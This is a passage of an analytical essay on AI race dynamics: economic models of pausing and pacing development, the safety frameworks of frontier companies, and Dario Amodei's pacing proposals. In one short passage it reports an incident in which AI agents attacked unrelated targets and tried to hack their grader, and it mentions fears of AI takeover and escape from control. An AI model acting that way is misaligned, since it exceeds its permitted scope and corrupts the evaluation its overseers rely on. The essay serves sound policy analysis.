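Speed helps only if more advanced technology eventually makes the world safe. Trammell and Aschenbrenner give an economic reason why it might. As people grow richer, extra consumption matters less to them and survival matters more, so they spend more on safety. The hazard would then rise at first and fall later. In one of their numerical examples, a sudden ten-year leap in technology raises the chance of long-term survival from about 65% to 65.7%.

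Step hazard, also called transition risk, complicates the argument. If the yearly hazard is proportional to the speed of progress, doubling the speed doubles the yearly hazard but halves the number of years needed for the same progress, so the total hazard stays the same. If the yearly hazard rises with the square of the speed, doubling the speed doubles the total. Stopping technological progress for good would avoid all further step hazard, but few people expect that to happen.

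In a newer version of the paper, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) conclude that the safest rate of technological growth is typically positive and may easily be high. A passage quoted in 2PM's *Strategy* (2026) adds that speed may help only up to a point. If the hazard rises more than proportionally with speed, the safest rate can be finite, but it stays above zero as long as there is any state hazard.

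These results concern a balanced acceleration of all technology, including the technology that protects people. Slowing AI capability while safety research continues at full speed is a different policy. Trammell and Aschenbrenner give an example in which technology makes the world more dangerous while separate safety measures improve over time, regardless of how fast technology grows. In this example, the chance of surviving indefinitely is 14% if technology grows with the square root of time, and zero if it grows more than in proportion to time. They write that their results are not an argument against regulating dangerous technologies.

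How much slowing down helps AI safety depends largely on whether safety improves with time or with capability. If it improves with time, a slower developer reaches each level of capability with better safeguards.

### A model in which safety improves with time

The economist Li Gan, whose estimates of the prize's effect appeared earlier, built a model of this kind. It covers a "takeoff period", which starts with an AI that fully automates software engineering and ends with one that surpasses top human experts in practically everything. The hazard at any moment is

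(h + k × speed) × exp(−S)

Here h is the state hazard per month at the current capability, k is the step hazard per unit of capability gained, and S is the stock of safety knowledge. A developer at full speed puts 50% of its compute into capability research, 5% into safety research and the rest into serving customers. At that rate, S grows by 0.086 a month, or about 1.03 a year. Since exp(−1.03) is about 0.36, a year of safety research removes almost two-thirds of the hazard at every later level of capability, which raises the danger threshold.

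Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, works out what a short pause is worth if the developer then continues exactly as it would have done:

value of a month = m × A − w

In this formula, m is the safety knowledge gained during the month, A is the cumulative hazard still ahead, and w is the monthly state hazard of the current system. At the start of the takeoff period, the formula gives 0.086 × 1.39 − 0.002, or about 0.117. A one-month pause would cut the chance of catastrophe from 75% to about 72%.

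The value of a pause falls as development goes on, because the current system becomes more dangerous to live with and less future hazard remains for new knowledge to reduce. The table shows how the value also depends on what the developer does with its compute during the pause.

| Use of compute during the pause | Value of a month at the start | When the value turns negative |
|---|---|---|
| All of it serves customers | 0.057 | Month 14.8 |
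| Safety research stays at 5% | 0.117 | Month 15.9 |
| Capability researchers' compute goes to safety | 0.255 | Month 16.7 |

The first row is above zero because Gan assumes that half of normal safety learning needs no compute of its own. For example, developers can learn from watching models they have already deployed.

Slowing down can also be harmful from the beginning. Suppose there is no step hazard, the state hazard does not depend on a system's capability, and safety knowledge grows at a constant rate. A fast and a slow developer then face the same hazard in any given month, but the slow one faces it for more months. With a state hazard of 0.05 a month before any safety work, the chance of catastrophe is 37% over an 18-month takeoff and 42% over 30 months. Delay helps in Gan's main scenario because more capable systems are more dangerous, and a slower developer knows more about safety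 when it reaches them.

The comparison also assumes that the danger ends with the takeoff period, perhaps because the final AI, if people still control it, helps make its successors safe. If the danger continued, there would be more of it left for late safety knowledge to reduce, and a late pause would look better.

### Racing compared with a common rule

Gan's race has three developers. Each gains from arriving early because it discounts later profits and because an early arrival improves its chance of winning a commercial prize. Each also counts only a third of the hazard its speed creates. The other two-thirds, which falls on the other developers, is the hazard externality.

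A common rule would set one share of compute for capability research, chosen to maximise the developers' combined expected profit. Each month of delay reduces the value of profits by 0.25%, so under the rule a further month is worthwhile if it lowers cumulative hazard by at least 0.0025. A developer that counts only a third of the hazard would need three times that reduction, 0.0075. A developer competing for the prize also gains 0.025 from each month of speed, so it would need a reduction of 0.0275 if it counts all the hazard, or about 0.083 if it counts only a third.

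| Incentives | Hazard reduction needed for one more month of delay | Compute for capability research | Takeoff period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common rule | 0.0025 | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
| Hazard externality only | 0.0075 | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Prize only | 0.0275 | 3.1% | 37 months | 33% |
| Both (racing) | 0.083 | 50% | 18 months | 75% |

Racing adds about 69 percentage points to the chance of catastrophe, and the share due to the prize depends on whether Gan removes the prize or the hazard externality first. If he removes the prize first, the chance falls from 75% to 12%, which is 91% of the increase. If he removes the hazard externality first, the chance falls to 33%, and removing the prize then accounts for only 39% of the increase. The 65% reported earlier is the average of these two shares. The order matters because a developer that ignores two-thirds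 of the hazard also needs a safety benefit three times as large before it will give up its chance at the prize.

The common rule in the table nearly halts capability research, and it works only because Gan assumes that compute keeps doubling every six months. After 69 months, the supply would be almost 2,900 times as large, so even 0.06% of it would be more than three times what capability research used at the start. Companies seem unlikely to buy chips at that rate for almost six years while barely using them to improve their models. If the common rule could delay the end of the takeoff period by no more than 12 months, the best rule would give capability research 7.7% of compute, and the chance of catastrophe would be 47%.

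Gan also considers a rule that makes every developer spend a quarter of its compute on safety but still lets them race. Developers would put all their remaining compute into capability research, leaving none for customers, and the chance of catastrophe would be 53.6%. His formulas give about 46% if they had kept capability research at 50%, so racing faster would cancel part of the benefit of the safety spending, as in the models of risk compensation. With the same safety spending and a common rule on speed, the chance would be 4.1%.

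### How much weight the numbers can bear

These figures come from a scenario and are not estimates. Gan took the main inputs, including the 18-month takeoff period and its 75% chance of catastrophe, from a worked example in *How to pace the US frontier* (2026) by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. The group also judged that a government cap on each company's risk, enforced by outside assessors, would lower the chance to 40%. Nobody has measured how productive safety research is. Gan treated the cap as a 12-month pause at the start and calculated how productive the research would have to be to bring the chance down to 40%.

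The race is also an input to the model. Gan assumed that racing developers put 50% of their compute into capability research, and set the strength of the prize so that they would choose that share. The model therefore can't be used as evidence that the prize drives real developers. It shows how strong the prize would have to be to produce that choice if the other assumptions were right.

If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25%, the common rule lowers it to 3.8%. The prize then accounts for 69% of the gap when removed first and 20% when removed second.

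For some inputs, no prize of any strength makes developers settle on 50%. This happens in any of four cases:

- The takeoff period is shorter than about 13 months.
- The chance of catastrophe at full speed is below about 11.8%.
- The chance after the 12-month pause is above about 49%.
- State hazard makes up more than about 79% of the total hazard at full speed.

The first two cases are plausible. Gan cites forecasts of the takeoff period with medians of 9 to 18 months, and surveys in which AI researchers' median estimates of the danger are 5% to 10%. Those surveys don't assume a full-speed takeoff, so a comparable figure should be higher. When the takeoff is very short, each month at a given capability is more dangerous, so slowing down adds more exposure. When the danger is low, discounting and the hazard externality are enough to push developers past 50% without any prize.

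The model may also understate the value of delay because it assumes that safety knowledge depends on the share of compute devoted to safety rather than the total amount. Researchers in the model learn no more per month from 5% of a supply that has grown a thousandfold than from 5% of the original supply.

### Does safety research need stronger models?

Sceptics of delay argue that researchers can't learn how to control dangerous systems until they have such systems to study. On this view, researchers would learn little from the weaker models available during a pause, and some of what they learned might not apply to later models.

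Gan tested a moderate form of this objection. In each case, the developer pauses for 12 months, moves its capability researchers' compute to safety, and then resumes its original path. Without the pause, the chance of catastrophe is 75%.

| Productivity of safety research at the end of the takeoff, compared with the start | Knowledge from the start still useful at the end | Best time to begin the pause | Chance of catastrophe if the pause begins at once | Chance if it begins at the best time |
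|---|---|---|---|---|
| The same | All | At once | 15% | 15% |
| Three times | All | At once | 15% | 15% |
| The same | Half | Month 2.1 | 31% | 31% |
| Three times | Half | Month 9.2 | 30% | 27% |

Waiting for better models helps noticeably only when safety research becomes more productive and early knowledge also loses much of its value. Even then, an immediate pause provides most of the benefit. But a sceptic could reasonably think the effect of stronger models is far larger than threefold. If researchers could learn nothing useful from the early models, an early pause would bring no safety knowledge.

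Anthropic has found and partly corrected real misbehaviour in its current models, so some useful research is clearly possible now. Gan cites Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, who argues that safety researchers can achieve much more with current models than they could with earlier ones. His argument supports using extra time now, but it also supports the sceptics' premise that better models improve the research.

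Gradual development may be a reasonable compromise. *Technology Speed Limits* (2026) models a society that learns about a technology's dangers both by developing it and by waiting. Development is risky because nobody can undo it, while waiting delays the benefits. Restraint now lets society stop later if the technology proves too dangerous. A speed limit therefore lets people study somewhat stronger systems without committing to build the strongest ones before they understand the danger.

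### What happens to the unused compute?

Companies may keep building data centres during a pause, and could use the accumulated compute to advance much faster than before once the pause ends. Gan notes that the AI Futures Project warns of such a burst of progress after an international agreement ends.

In Gan's model, this catch-up can reduce the danger. Suppose safety research achieves nothing and a developer pauses for 12 months at the start. Living longer with the first system adds 0.028 to cumulative hazard, but the developer then passes through the more dangerous levels faster, which subtracts 0.201. As a result, the chance of catastrophe falls by almost 5 percentage points. A pause that begins after month 12.8 raises that chance, because the system people are living with is more dangerous by then.

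That result assumes step hazard is proportional to speed, as in Trammell and Aschenbrenner's neutral case. If the hazard rises more than proportionally, for instance because researchers have no time to test one system before they build the next, the catch-up could make the pause harmful.

A limit that continued after the pause would reduce this problem. If compute doubles every six months, a developer that pauses for a year ends up with four times as much. It could then progress as fast as it would have without the pause using 12.5% of its compute instead of 50%, and use the rest for safety research and customers. But someone would have to enforce the limit when breaking it would bring the largest gain in speed.

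### What if less careful rivals catch up?

A delay can also let a less careful developer or country take the lead. According to Gan, the AI Futures Project puts the leading country four to eight months ahead of its closest rival, and estimates that the rival would need about a year to catch up if the leader's progress stopped. This suggests that the leader could delay for about a year without losing its lead, but probably not for the 51 extra months of Gan's common rule.

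A year's delay could still be valuable if developers used it for safety research. All the delays in the table last 12 months, and the figures come from the same scenario.

| Use of the delay | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|
| No delay | 75% |
| Slower capability research throughout, with 5% of compute for safety | 47% |
| A pause at the start with 5% for safety, then the original path | 40% |
| The same pause, with capability researchers' compute moved to safety | 15% |
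| A pause with all compute in safety, then the original path with all spare compute in safety | 2% |

(The 40% is the judgment that Gan used to set the productivity of safety research, so it isn't a separate finding.)

The last policy would leave developers with no compute for customers for 30 months, which would be hard for any company to survive. In a milder version, developers spend 7.5 months entirely on safety research, then follow the original path with about 21% of their compute in capability research, 40% in safety and 39% serving customers. That leaves an 8% chance of catastrophe. Gan puts the cost at about half the value of AI services over the first two years. Over five years it falls to 4.1%, because services recover after the takeoff period.

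These calculations treat the rival as a fixed deadline and leave out the danger from its systems. If the rival is less careful and keeps catching up, the leader's delay may raise the chance that the rival builds the most dangerous system first.

If only one developer slows down, the benefit is much smaller. In Gan's race between three equally careful developers, if one adopts the 0.06% share from the common rule and the other two remain free to race, those two slow only from 50% to 35%. The chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 57%, about a quarter of the reduction from applying the same limit to all three.

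## Will rivals wait for safety to catch up?

In Gan's model, each developer chooses one speed and keeps to it. Real developers can watch their rivals and respond, so one might slow down in the hope that the others will follow. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Racing to Ruin*, quote two chief executives who seem to want this. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said in January 2026 that he thought he would support a pause if he knew every competitor would pause too. Dario Amodei of Anthropic agreed, but added that such a deal would be very hard to enforce.

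Formal models differ on whether rivals would wait. The answer depends on how fast safety improves, how soon each rival can see what the other is doing, and what a rival that waits could still gain.

### Two firms and a rising threshold

*Cooperating against Catastrophe*, a later paper by the same two economists, models two firms that can change speed at any time, from 0 (a complete pause) to 1 (full speed). The danger threshold rises at a constant speed g, slower than full speed. No catastrophe can happen while the more capable firm is at or below the threshold. Above it there is a hazard, which may grow as that firm gets further past the threshold. A catastrophe permanently ends both firms' profits.

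Alpha (α) measures how much a firm gains from its own capability, and beta (β) measures how much it loses from its rival's. If α is 2 and β is 1, a capability gain of 0.01 raises a firm's profit by about 2% and lowers its rival's by about 1%. If both firms advance by 0.01, each firm's profit rises by about 1%.

A firm that races develops at full speed forever, while one that paces keeps to the threshold. When two pacing firms are at the threshold, both develop at speed g.

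Suppose the hazard is 0.3 per period at any distance above the threshold. A period is the time a firm at full speed takes to gain one unit of capability. This hazard reduces expected profits as much as a fall of 0.3 in their growth rate would, so a firm can compare it with the gain from racing. If g is 0.8, racing adds 0.2 more units of capability per period than pacing. If the rival keeps up, racing raises the growth rate of profits by 0.2 × (2 − 1) = 0.2, which is less than the hazard. If the rival's speed doesn't depend on whether the firm races, racing raises the growth rate by 0.2 × 2 = 0.4, which is more than the hazard.

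These two gains are the cutoffs in the model's main result:

- If the hazard is below (1 − g)(α − β), racing pays even when the rival keeps up. Of the two strategies, only racing is an equilibrium.
- If the hazard is above (1 − g)α, a firm that is ahead does better by holding back for a time, even if its rival never slows. Only pacing is an equilibrium.
- Between the cutoffs, both are equilibria, and each firm's best choice depends on what it expects of the other.

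| Speed of the threshold (g) | Lower cutoff | Upper cutoff | Equilibrium with a hazard of 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.0 | Racing |
| 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.4 | Racing or pacing |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.2 | Pacing |

When the hazard grows with distance, the model uses an "effective hazard", the constant hazard that would make racing from the threshold as attractive as it is under the growing hazard.

If the firms in the first row discount future profits at a rate of 3 per period, as in the paper's examples, racing is worth 0.435 to each firm per unit of current profit and pacing is worth 0.400. Both firms prefer to race, so they are not in a prisoner's dilemma, and a promise to slow down together would not interest them. People outside the firms may prefer pacing, since a race that never stops eventually ends in catastrophe. Fudenberg and Koh assume that firms count only their own lost profits,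 and note that pacing would be easier to sustain if the firms also counted harm to others.

In the middle row, both firms prefer mutual pacing, which is worth 0.455 to each, but neither can bring it about alone. They can sustain it if each paces as long as the other does and threatens to race forever if the other stops. The threat is believable because racing is the best reply to a rival that races.

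Another of the paper's examples, also between the cutoffs, lacks that understanding. A leader at the threshold is 0.1 units ahead of a rival that will race whatever the leader does. Racing at once is worth 0.3448 to the leader, while pacing until the rival catches up and then racing is worth 0.3396. Pacing would avoid danger for a while but lose the lead, so the leader doesn't slow down.

Whether firms wait also depends on where they start. Even in the last row, firms already far above the threshold will not wait, because they would have to forgo growth and live with the hazard until safety caught up. With the numbers used here, two firms that are level with each other pause if they are less than about 0.075 units above the threshold, and otherwise race forever. If AI developers have already gone well beyond what they can handle safely, the conditions for pacing may come too late.

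### Why steady progress works differently from a breakthrough

Faster safety progress favours pacing in this model because a firm that waits gives up less. If the threshold rises at 0.9, a firm that keeps to it gives up a tenth of its possible progress, compared with half at 0.5.

A one-off gain has no such effect. Suppose g is 0.5 and a breakthrough raises the threshold by one unit. Firms at the old threshold gain on the new one by 0.5 units per period, so they can race safely for two periods before reaching it. They then face the same choice as before and keep racing. A breakthrough could do more for firms that are slightly too far above the threshold to wait, by bringing them close enough that they would pause.

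Pacing firms also use every safety improvement to increase capability, which looks like the risk compensation described earlier. It does no harm here because the hazard is zero at the threshold and both firms know exactly where that is. In Trammell's model, every increase in capability adds some danger. Real developers don't know exactly where the threshold is, so the favourable result is less certain for them.

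Even steady safety progress may not be enough to make rivals wait. Suppose the hazard is zero at the threshold and rises in proportion to the distance above it. When g is close to 1, racing firms advance only slightly faster than safety, so they face little danger for a long time. With the same α, β and discount rate, the firms can never sustain permanent pacing if the hazard rises by less than 2 per unit of distance. If it rises by less than 4, racing remains an equilibrium however close g is to 1.

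### If the firms had to pay for safety

The danger threshold in this model moves independently of both firms because Fudenberg and Koh fix g in advance, as if others did the safety research. The following inference considers firms that could pay to raise g. It uses the same numbers and a constant hazard of 0.3.

Raising g brings the firms nothing while it stays below 0.7, because they still race, and racing is worth 0.435 to each whatever g is. At 0.9 they pace, which is worth 0.476 to each, or 9.5% more. Raising g from 0.5 to 0.9 is therefore worth 9.5% of a firm's racing value to each firm, or 19% to the two together. If it cost 15% of that value, neither firm would pay for it alone, although both would gain by splitting the cost. If it cost 8%, either firm would pay if it had to, but each would rather the other did. This is the same problem as in the two-player game, except that the firms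 are now paying for a faster rise in the threshold instead of a higher threshold.

Pacing might also make safety research easier, because a firm developing at half speed has researchers and compute to spare, while a racing firm must divert them from development. Firms could therefore get stuck in a cycle where slow safety progress leads them to race and racing leads them to neglect safety. Outside funding large enough to raise g past the cutoff could break this cycle, but a smaller amount might change nothing.

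### What hidden progress does to restraint

The threat that sustains pacing works only if each firm can tell when the other breaks away. AI companies use their most capable models internally before releasing them, so a rival may notice late. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* models this delay as a fixed lag before a new system becomes visible and starts to affect profits and danger.

A firm that secretly races builds a lead during the lag before its rival finds out. The rival then starts racing too, but it never closes the gap. With a hazard of 0.3 and g at 0.8, the firms can sustain pacing only if the lag is shorter than about 0.31 periods. At that limit, a secret racer would build a lead of 0.06 units, and the extra profit from that lead would just offset the added danger.

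If the hazard is above the upper cutoff, pacing can last however long the lag, because it doesn't rely on the threat. (This part of the paper uses a looser definition of equilibrium, under which racing is always an equilibrium too. If two firms are level and one races, the other can't reduce the danger by slowing down.)

Fudenberg and Koh conclude that firms can benefit from committing to reveal internal progress before release. They suggest that outside evaluators such as METR could work inside the companies and report on that progress. This seems to conflict with the race model of Armstrong and colleagues, in which knowing everyone's capability often makes disaster more likely. But the teams in that model choose their safety level only once, so they cannot use what they learn to reward a rival for restraint or punish a rival for racing ahead.

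*Racing to Ruin* gives a reason for caution. In its model, a firm that stops cannot restart, and only further development creates danger, as if the firms were approaching a fixed threshold at an unknown level. If each firm immediately sees when the other stops, both stop in finite time, provided the hazard eventually outweighs the gain from going further. If there is a delay in seeing this, each firm would rather stop second, because the first to stop loses ground until its rival notices.

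Faster detection can then make things worse if the firms barely trust each other. In one of the paper's examples, each firm thinks there is only about an 8% chance that its rival is rational, and expects an irrational rival never to stop.

| Average time before a firm notices that its rival has stopped | What rational firms do |
|---|---|
| More than 2.3 periods | Both stop at once, or both race forever |
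| 0.56 to 2.3 periods | Both race forever |
| Less than 0.56 periods | One may stop first and a rational rival then follows |

When detection is slow, waiting for proof that the rival has stopped is dangerous, so two rational firms can agree to stop together. Somewhat faster detection makes it tempting to wait for that proof, and if both firms wait, neither stops. Stopping first becomes worthwhile only when detection is faster still. Partial transparency could therefore be worse than either extreme, though only within a certain range of distrust.

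Gan considers a different kind of openness, in which every developer publishes its capability findings immediately. No developer could then get ahead, and each one's research would advance all the others, so each would take account of all the danger it added. In his model, they would slow to the pace of a common rule. He acknowledges that real releases are late and incomplete, and that they help foreign rivals. His hazard represents loss of control, so the result excludes the extra misuse that open publication could allow.

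### When a player deploys at a loss

David Tan's pre-emption model gives much less reason for hope. Tan, a finance scholar, first published it in 2025 as *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* and revised it in 2026. Two players race to deploy AGI, and the game ends when one of them does. The leader takes most or all of the AGI's value if it is safe, but both players suffer the same loss if it isn't.

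Suppose deployment costs 10, AGI is worth 20 to the winner and nothing to the loser, the chance that it is safe is 80%, and each player loses 100 in a catastrophe. The leader expects 16 − 20 − 10 = −14. The follower expects −20, since it faces the same risk and wins nothing. Each player would therefore rather lead, even though the leader expects a loss. If each player lost 1,000 in a catastrophe instead, the leader would expect −194 and the follower −200. Leading would still be better by 6, because the shared loss cancels out.

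More generally, a player here would rather lead than follow whenever AGI is worth more than 12.5. Deployment is worthwhile in itself only above 37.5, and Tan calls the range between these values the "suicide region". If the loss from a catastrophe is 1,000, the region extends from 12.5 to 262.5. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also find that firms may race for an AGI with a negative expected value, but only above a critical number of firms, whereas two players are enough in Tan's model.

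Better safety shrinks this range but doesn't make players wait. If the chance that AGI is safe rises to 90%, deployment becomes worthwhile above 22.2 instead of 37.5. The value at which players prefer to lead also falls, from 12.5 to 11.1, so they deploy slightly sooner.

In the model, safety improves with the time spent on research before deployment, at a rate that neither player controls. Tan sketches an extension in which players choose how much to invest in safety. He tentatively expects different investments to lead to different levels of safety, which gives the safer player the reason to hurry described earlier. In the example, suppose one player's AGI has an 80% chance of being safe and its rival's has a 70% chance. Going first reduces the safer player's expected loss from catastrophe by 10, which covers the cost of deployment, so it would prefer to lead if AGI had any value to it.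 So if safety research protects only the system of the player that funds it, investing more could speed up the race.

*A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism for De-escalating the AGI Race* (Kapelko, 2026) proposes that a third party pay for alignment research instead. This go-between arranges deals in which developers share compute and data, and funds the research by charging a fee for the harm caused by speeding up the race. Each month of waiting then adds more safety. The range in which players deploy at a loss eventually closes, provided that the research does little to speed up capability.

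The range can close before AGI is perfectly safe only if the loser also keeps part of the prize. If the loser keeps 10% in the example above, the chance that AGI is safe has to reach 98.75% for the range to close. A fund might take too long to raise it that far. Kapelko's estimate of the time needed depends on how efficiently spending improves safety, which nobody has measured.

Tan's remedies change the payoffs directly. If the leader faced an extra liability of 200, twice what a catastrophe costs one player, the players in the example would deploy only when it was worthwhile for the two combined. A rule that gave the loser 40% of the prize would have the same effect. Tan concedes that nobody could put up enough money to cover twice the cost of a global catastrophe.

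### When a pause serves both sides

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) reaches the opposite conclusion about large catastrophes. In its model, two states each choose whether to pause or race towards superintelligence, AI that greatly exceeds human ability in almost every field. A state that wins by racing has a 15% chance of losing control of its system, which harms both states equally. A state that wins after pausing avoids this risk, but pausing makes winning less likely.

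The table shows a state's expected payoff when it and its rival are equally capable and the loser gets nothing. A safe win is worth 1, and the model's uncertainty setting is 0.1. At that setting, a state that races against a pausing rival wins 82% of the time.

| Cost of losing control | Both pause | Race while the rival pauses | Pause while the rival races | Both race | Equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
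| 1 | 0.50 | 0.57 | 0.06 | 0.28 | Both race |
| 5 | 0.50 | 0.08 | −0.43 | −0.33 | Both pause, or both race |
| 10 | 0.50 | −0.53 | −1.04 | −1.08 | Both pause |

If the damage from a catastrophe is set at 1, the two states face a prisoner's dilemma. Above about 1.6, each will pause if it expects the other to, and above about 8.9, each will pause even if the other races. The prospect of a larger catastrophe therefore makes states more willing to pause, as in Barrett's treaty model.

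A capability gap between the two states makes a joint pause harder, because the state behind has more to gain from racing. Racing gives a state the same advantage as a head start of 0.15 on the model's capability scale. If one state is ahead by 0.2 and the model's cost parameter is between about 1.4 and 3.6, the leader pauses and the other state races.

Roussel and colleagues argue that governments increasingly see loss of control as costly. They point to open letters, opinion polls, and the safety institutes that several countries founded in 2023 and 2024. This evidence suggests growing concern, but it doesn't show whether any government puts the cost above 1.6 times the value of winning. The states in the model also share one estimate of the cost, while real governments may have very different ones.

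### Which assumptions drive the disagreement?

Whether rivals will pause depends heavily on what they can still gain by pausing. In the moratorium model, a pause is a slower and completely safe way of continuing, so two states that pause still have an even chance of winning. Suppose instead that a pausing state builds nothing, and that two pausing states each get 0. A joint pause is then stable only if the harm from losing control is above about 5.7, rather than 1.6. However great that harm, a state would not pause against a racing rival, because the danger would be 15% whether or not it joined the race, and joining would give it an even chance of winning. The expected harm therefore cancels out of its choice, as Tan also found.

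Tan's pessimism depends on assuming that the rival will accelerate regardless. In the first example of his model, a player that deploys expects a payoff of −14, but if neither deployed, each would get 0. A player confident that its rival would wait would therefore wait too, and the players would face a coordination game. Tan discusses a model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon in which restraint can be stable for this reason. He replies that their model describes players who have not yet started to race, whereas his are already racing.

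In one respect, AI development is currently closer to the model in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* than to Tan's. Companies release new systems repeatedly, respond to one another's releases and can resume after a pause, so there is time to reward restraint. However, they have no threshold that everyone can see. Tan's model would fit better if a single deployment could permanently decide the contest.

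Tan expects reliable monitoring to calm the early stages of a race, because a leader that knows its rival is far from being able to deploy has time to wait. But near the end of the same race, a player that learns its rival is about to deploy may rush to deploy an unsafe system first.

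## How can a limit follow a danger point that moves?

Rivals who agree to wait still need to know how far each may go. A fixed limit is a number set in advance, such as a cap on the computing power used to train a model, or the temperature limit in a climate treaty. A conditional limit lets a developer go further once it has shown that its safeguards can handle the extra danger.

In the two-player game, where the threshold starts at 8, a fixed limit of 4 each gives neither player a reason to invest in safety, because neither could use the extra room. A conditional limit could let each player go to 4 plus the room its own safety has created. As before, players who keep the room they create invest in four units of safety each and go to 10, so a conditional limit can give developers a reason to invest in it.

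A limit that moves with the threshold works only if someone can measure safety. If one player got credit for four units of safety it never bought, each player would raise its activity to 10 while the threshold was only 14, and both would suffer the catastrophe. With the fixed limit, an inspector has to measure only activity. But if the threshold fell to 6, perhaps because better tools had made existing models more dangerous, two players who each obeyed the limit of 4 would together cause the catastrophe.

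| | Fixed limit | Conditional limit |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides that the threshold has moved | Whoever can change the number, such as a legislature | Whoever judges the safeguards: the company, an auditor or an agency |
| What a company can game | It can make progress in ways the number doesn't count | It can pass weak tests or present a weak argument as a strong one |
| What happens if a rival ignores it | An audit can establish the breach, but others still have to respond | The rival can claim that its safeguards are good enough |

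*On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* (Carlsmith, 2026) distinguishes safety progress, risk evaluation and capability restraint (the ability to hold development back when necessary). A fixed limit mainly requires restraint, while a conditional limit also requires risk evaluation good enough to tell real safety progress from apparent progress.

### The limits companies set for themselves

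Many developers have written their own conditional limits. According to Bengio and colleagues, 12 companies published or updated safety frameworks in 2025. These frameworks typically contain "if-then" commitments, which require the company to have certain safeguards in place if a model reaches a certain capability. Most remain voluntary, although a few jurisdictions have begun to write some of the practices into law.

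The frameworks that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind used in 2025 all tied safeguards to what a model could do. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy required stronger filters and better protection against theft for a model that could significantly help people with basic technical training make biological or chemical weapons. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework required safeguards before release for a model with "High" capability in an area such as hacking, and also during development for one with "Critical" capability. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework defined "critical capability levels" and matched them with security measures and controls on deployment.

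In each case, the company itself decided whether a model had reached the level and whether the safeguards were sufficient. It could also rewrite the framework.

All three companies also allowed for rivals that were less careful. In its 2025 policy, Anthropic said it might lower its required safeguards if another developer passed the same capability level without equivalent protection, because Anthropic would then add little to the total risk. It promised to acknowledge the overall danger and press the US government to act. In the February 2026 version, Anthropic separated the measures it would take regardless of its competitors from those it thought the whole industry should adopt.

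OpenAI's April 2025 framework allowed it to adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first have to confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and judge that it would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. Google DeepMind wrote in February 2025 that its adoption of its own protocols might depend on whether others adopted similar ones.

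The argument behind these clauses is stronger for misuse than for loss of control. If attackers can already use a rival's unprotected model, a second unprotected model may give them little extra help. But if each of two systems has an independent 10% chance of escaping its developer's control and causing a catastrophe, adding the second raises the total chance from 10% to 19%, almost as large an increase as the first caused.

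Such a clause can also act as a threat, like the one that sustains pacing in Fudenberg and Koh's model. A company that values its rivals' restraint has a reason not to trigger the clause. But a reckless company that doesn't care about their restraint could trigger it and release all the others from their commitments.

### Amodei's proposals for pacing

Two essays by Dario Amodei propose conditions that would apply to more than one company. The first, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), gives two reasons for slowing down. One is that AI progress had accelerated since about the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build its successors. The other is the Hugging Face incident, in which a group of OpenAI's agents attacked targets unrelated to their task and tried to hack the system that graded them. Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months, a group that was more capable but no better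 aligned could take over the internet with a network of hijacked computers.

Amodei doesn't define pacing as a halt to training. He means that companies should take enough time to align and safeguard their models, and that outside evaluators should confirm that they have. His plan has three steps:

1. Companies give outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of unchecked progress.
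3. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones.

Anthropic committed to the first step alone. Amodei considers it the key to verifying any promise about pacing, and compares the evaluators to the supervisors that regulators sometimes place inside banks.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) rejects the idea that building AI is like rolling dice with a fixed chance of disaster. He describes the size of the risk as "something we could change with our actions", which is the same idea as a movable threshold.

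Amodei proposes legislation with five elements: risk assessments, outside testing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on self-improvement, and pacing of the frontier. Pacing would let the government block the training or deployment of models that reach certain capabilities without matching improvements in safety and security. The company couldn't waive this conditional limit. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, also quotes Amodei as saying that states should be free to go beyond most of the federal rules, and that companies that follow those rules should still be liable for harm they negligently cause.

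Under the speed limit, by contrast, a company would have to wait an initial 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more capable new model to improve later ones, and an agency could lengthen the wait. Enforcers could apply this rule without locating the danger threshold, but they would have to decide what counts as "significantly more capable". A company might avoid the wait by dividing one large improvement into several small ones.

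Lifland (2026) estimates the effect in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, written for the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group whose scenario Gan used. A wait of 60 to 90 days would postpone the full automation of AI research by a median of about two months, and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about 3.5 to 5 months. Lifland makes the generous assumptions that the rule starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement.

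Lifland's larger disagreement with Amodei is about how long it will take to make AI safe. Amodei thinks the right choices can make the risks very small. Lifland expects this to take many years of slower development, far longer than the US lead over China, so he thinks it will require an international agreement.

### The case for and against safety cases

A safety case is an argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. In the AI Futures Project's scenario, the government cap on each company's risk is a conditional limit of this kind.

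The AI Futures Project estimates that the cap, one of its proposals for US regulation, would still leave a 40% chance of catastrophe. The group's more ambitious Plan A would pace AI through an international agreement, but it considers its domestic proposals promising for international use too, with some changes.

The group nevertheless argues against relying on safety cases now. *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now* (Westover, 2026) compares the approach to driving towards a cliff and planning to brake near the edge. Even if the driver knows exactly where the edge is, the brakes may work more slowly than expected.

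The faster capabilities advance, the earlier developers also have to begin stopping. Suppose they gain one level of capability a year and need two months to recognise a problem and stop. They have to begin that process a sixth of a level before the threshold. If AI speeds up their research fourfold, they have to begin two-thirds of a level before it. A conditional limit therefore needs a larger safety margin when progress speeds up, which is also when companies are most eager to use up the margin they have.

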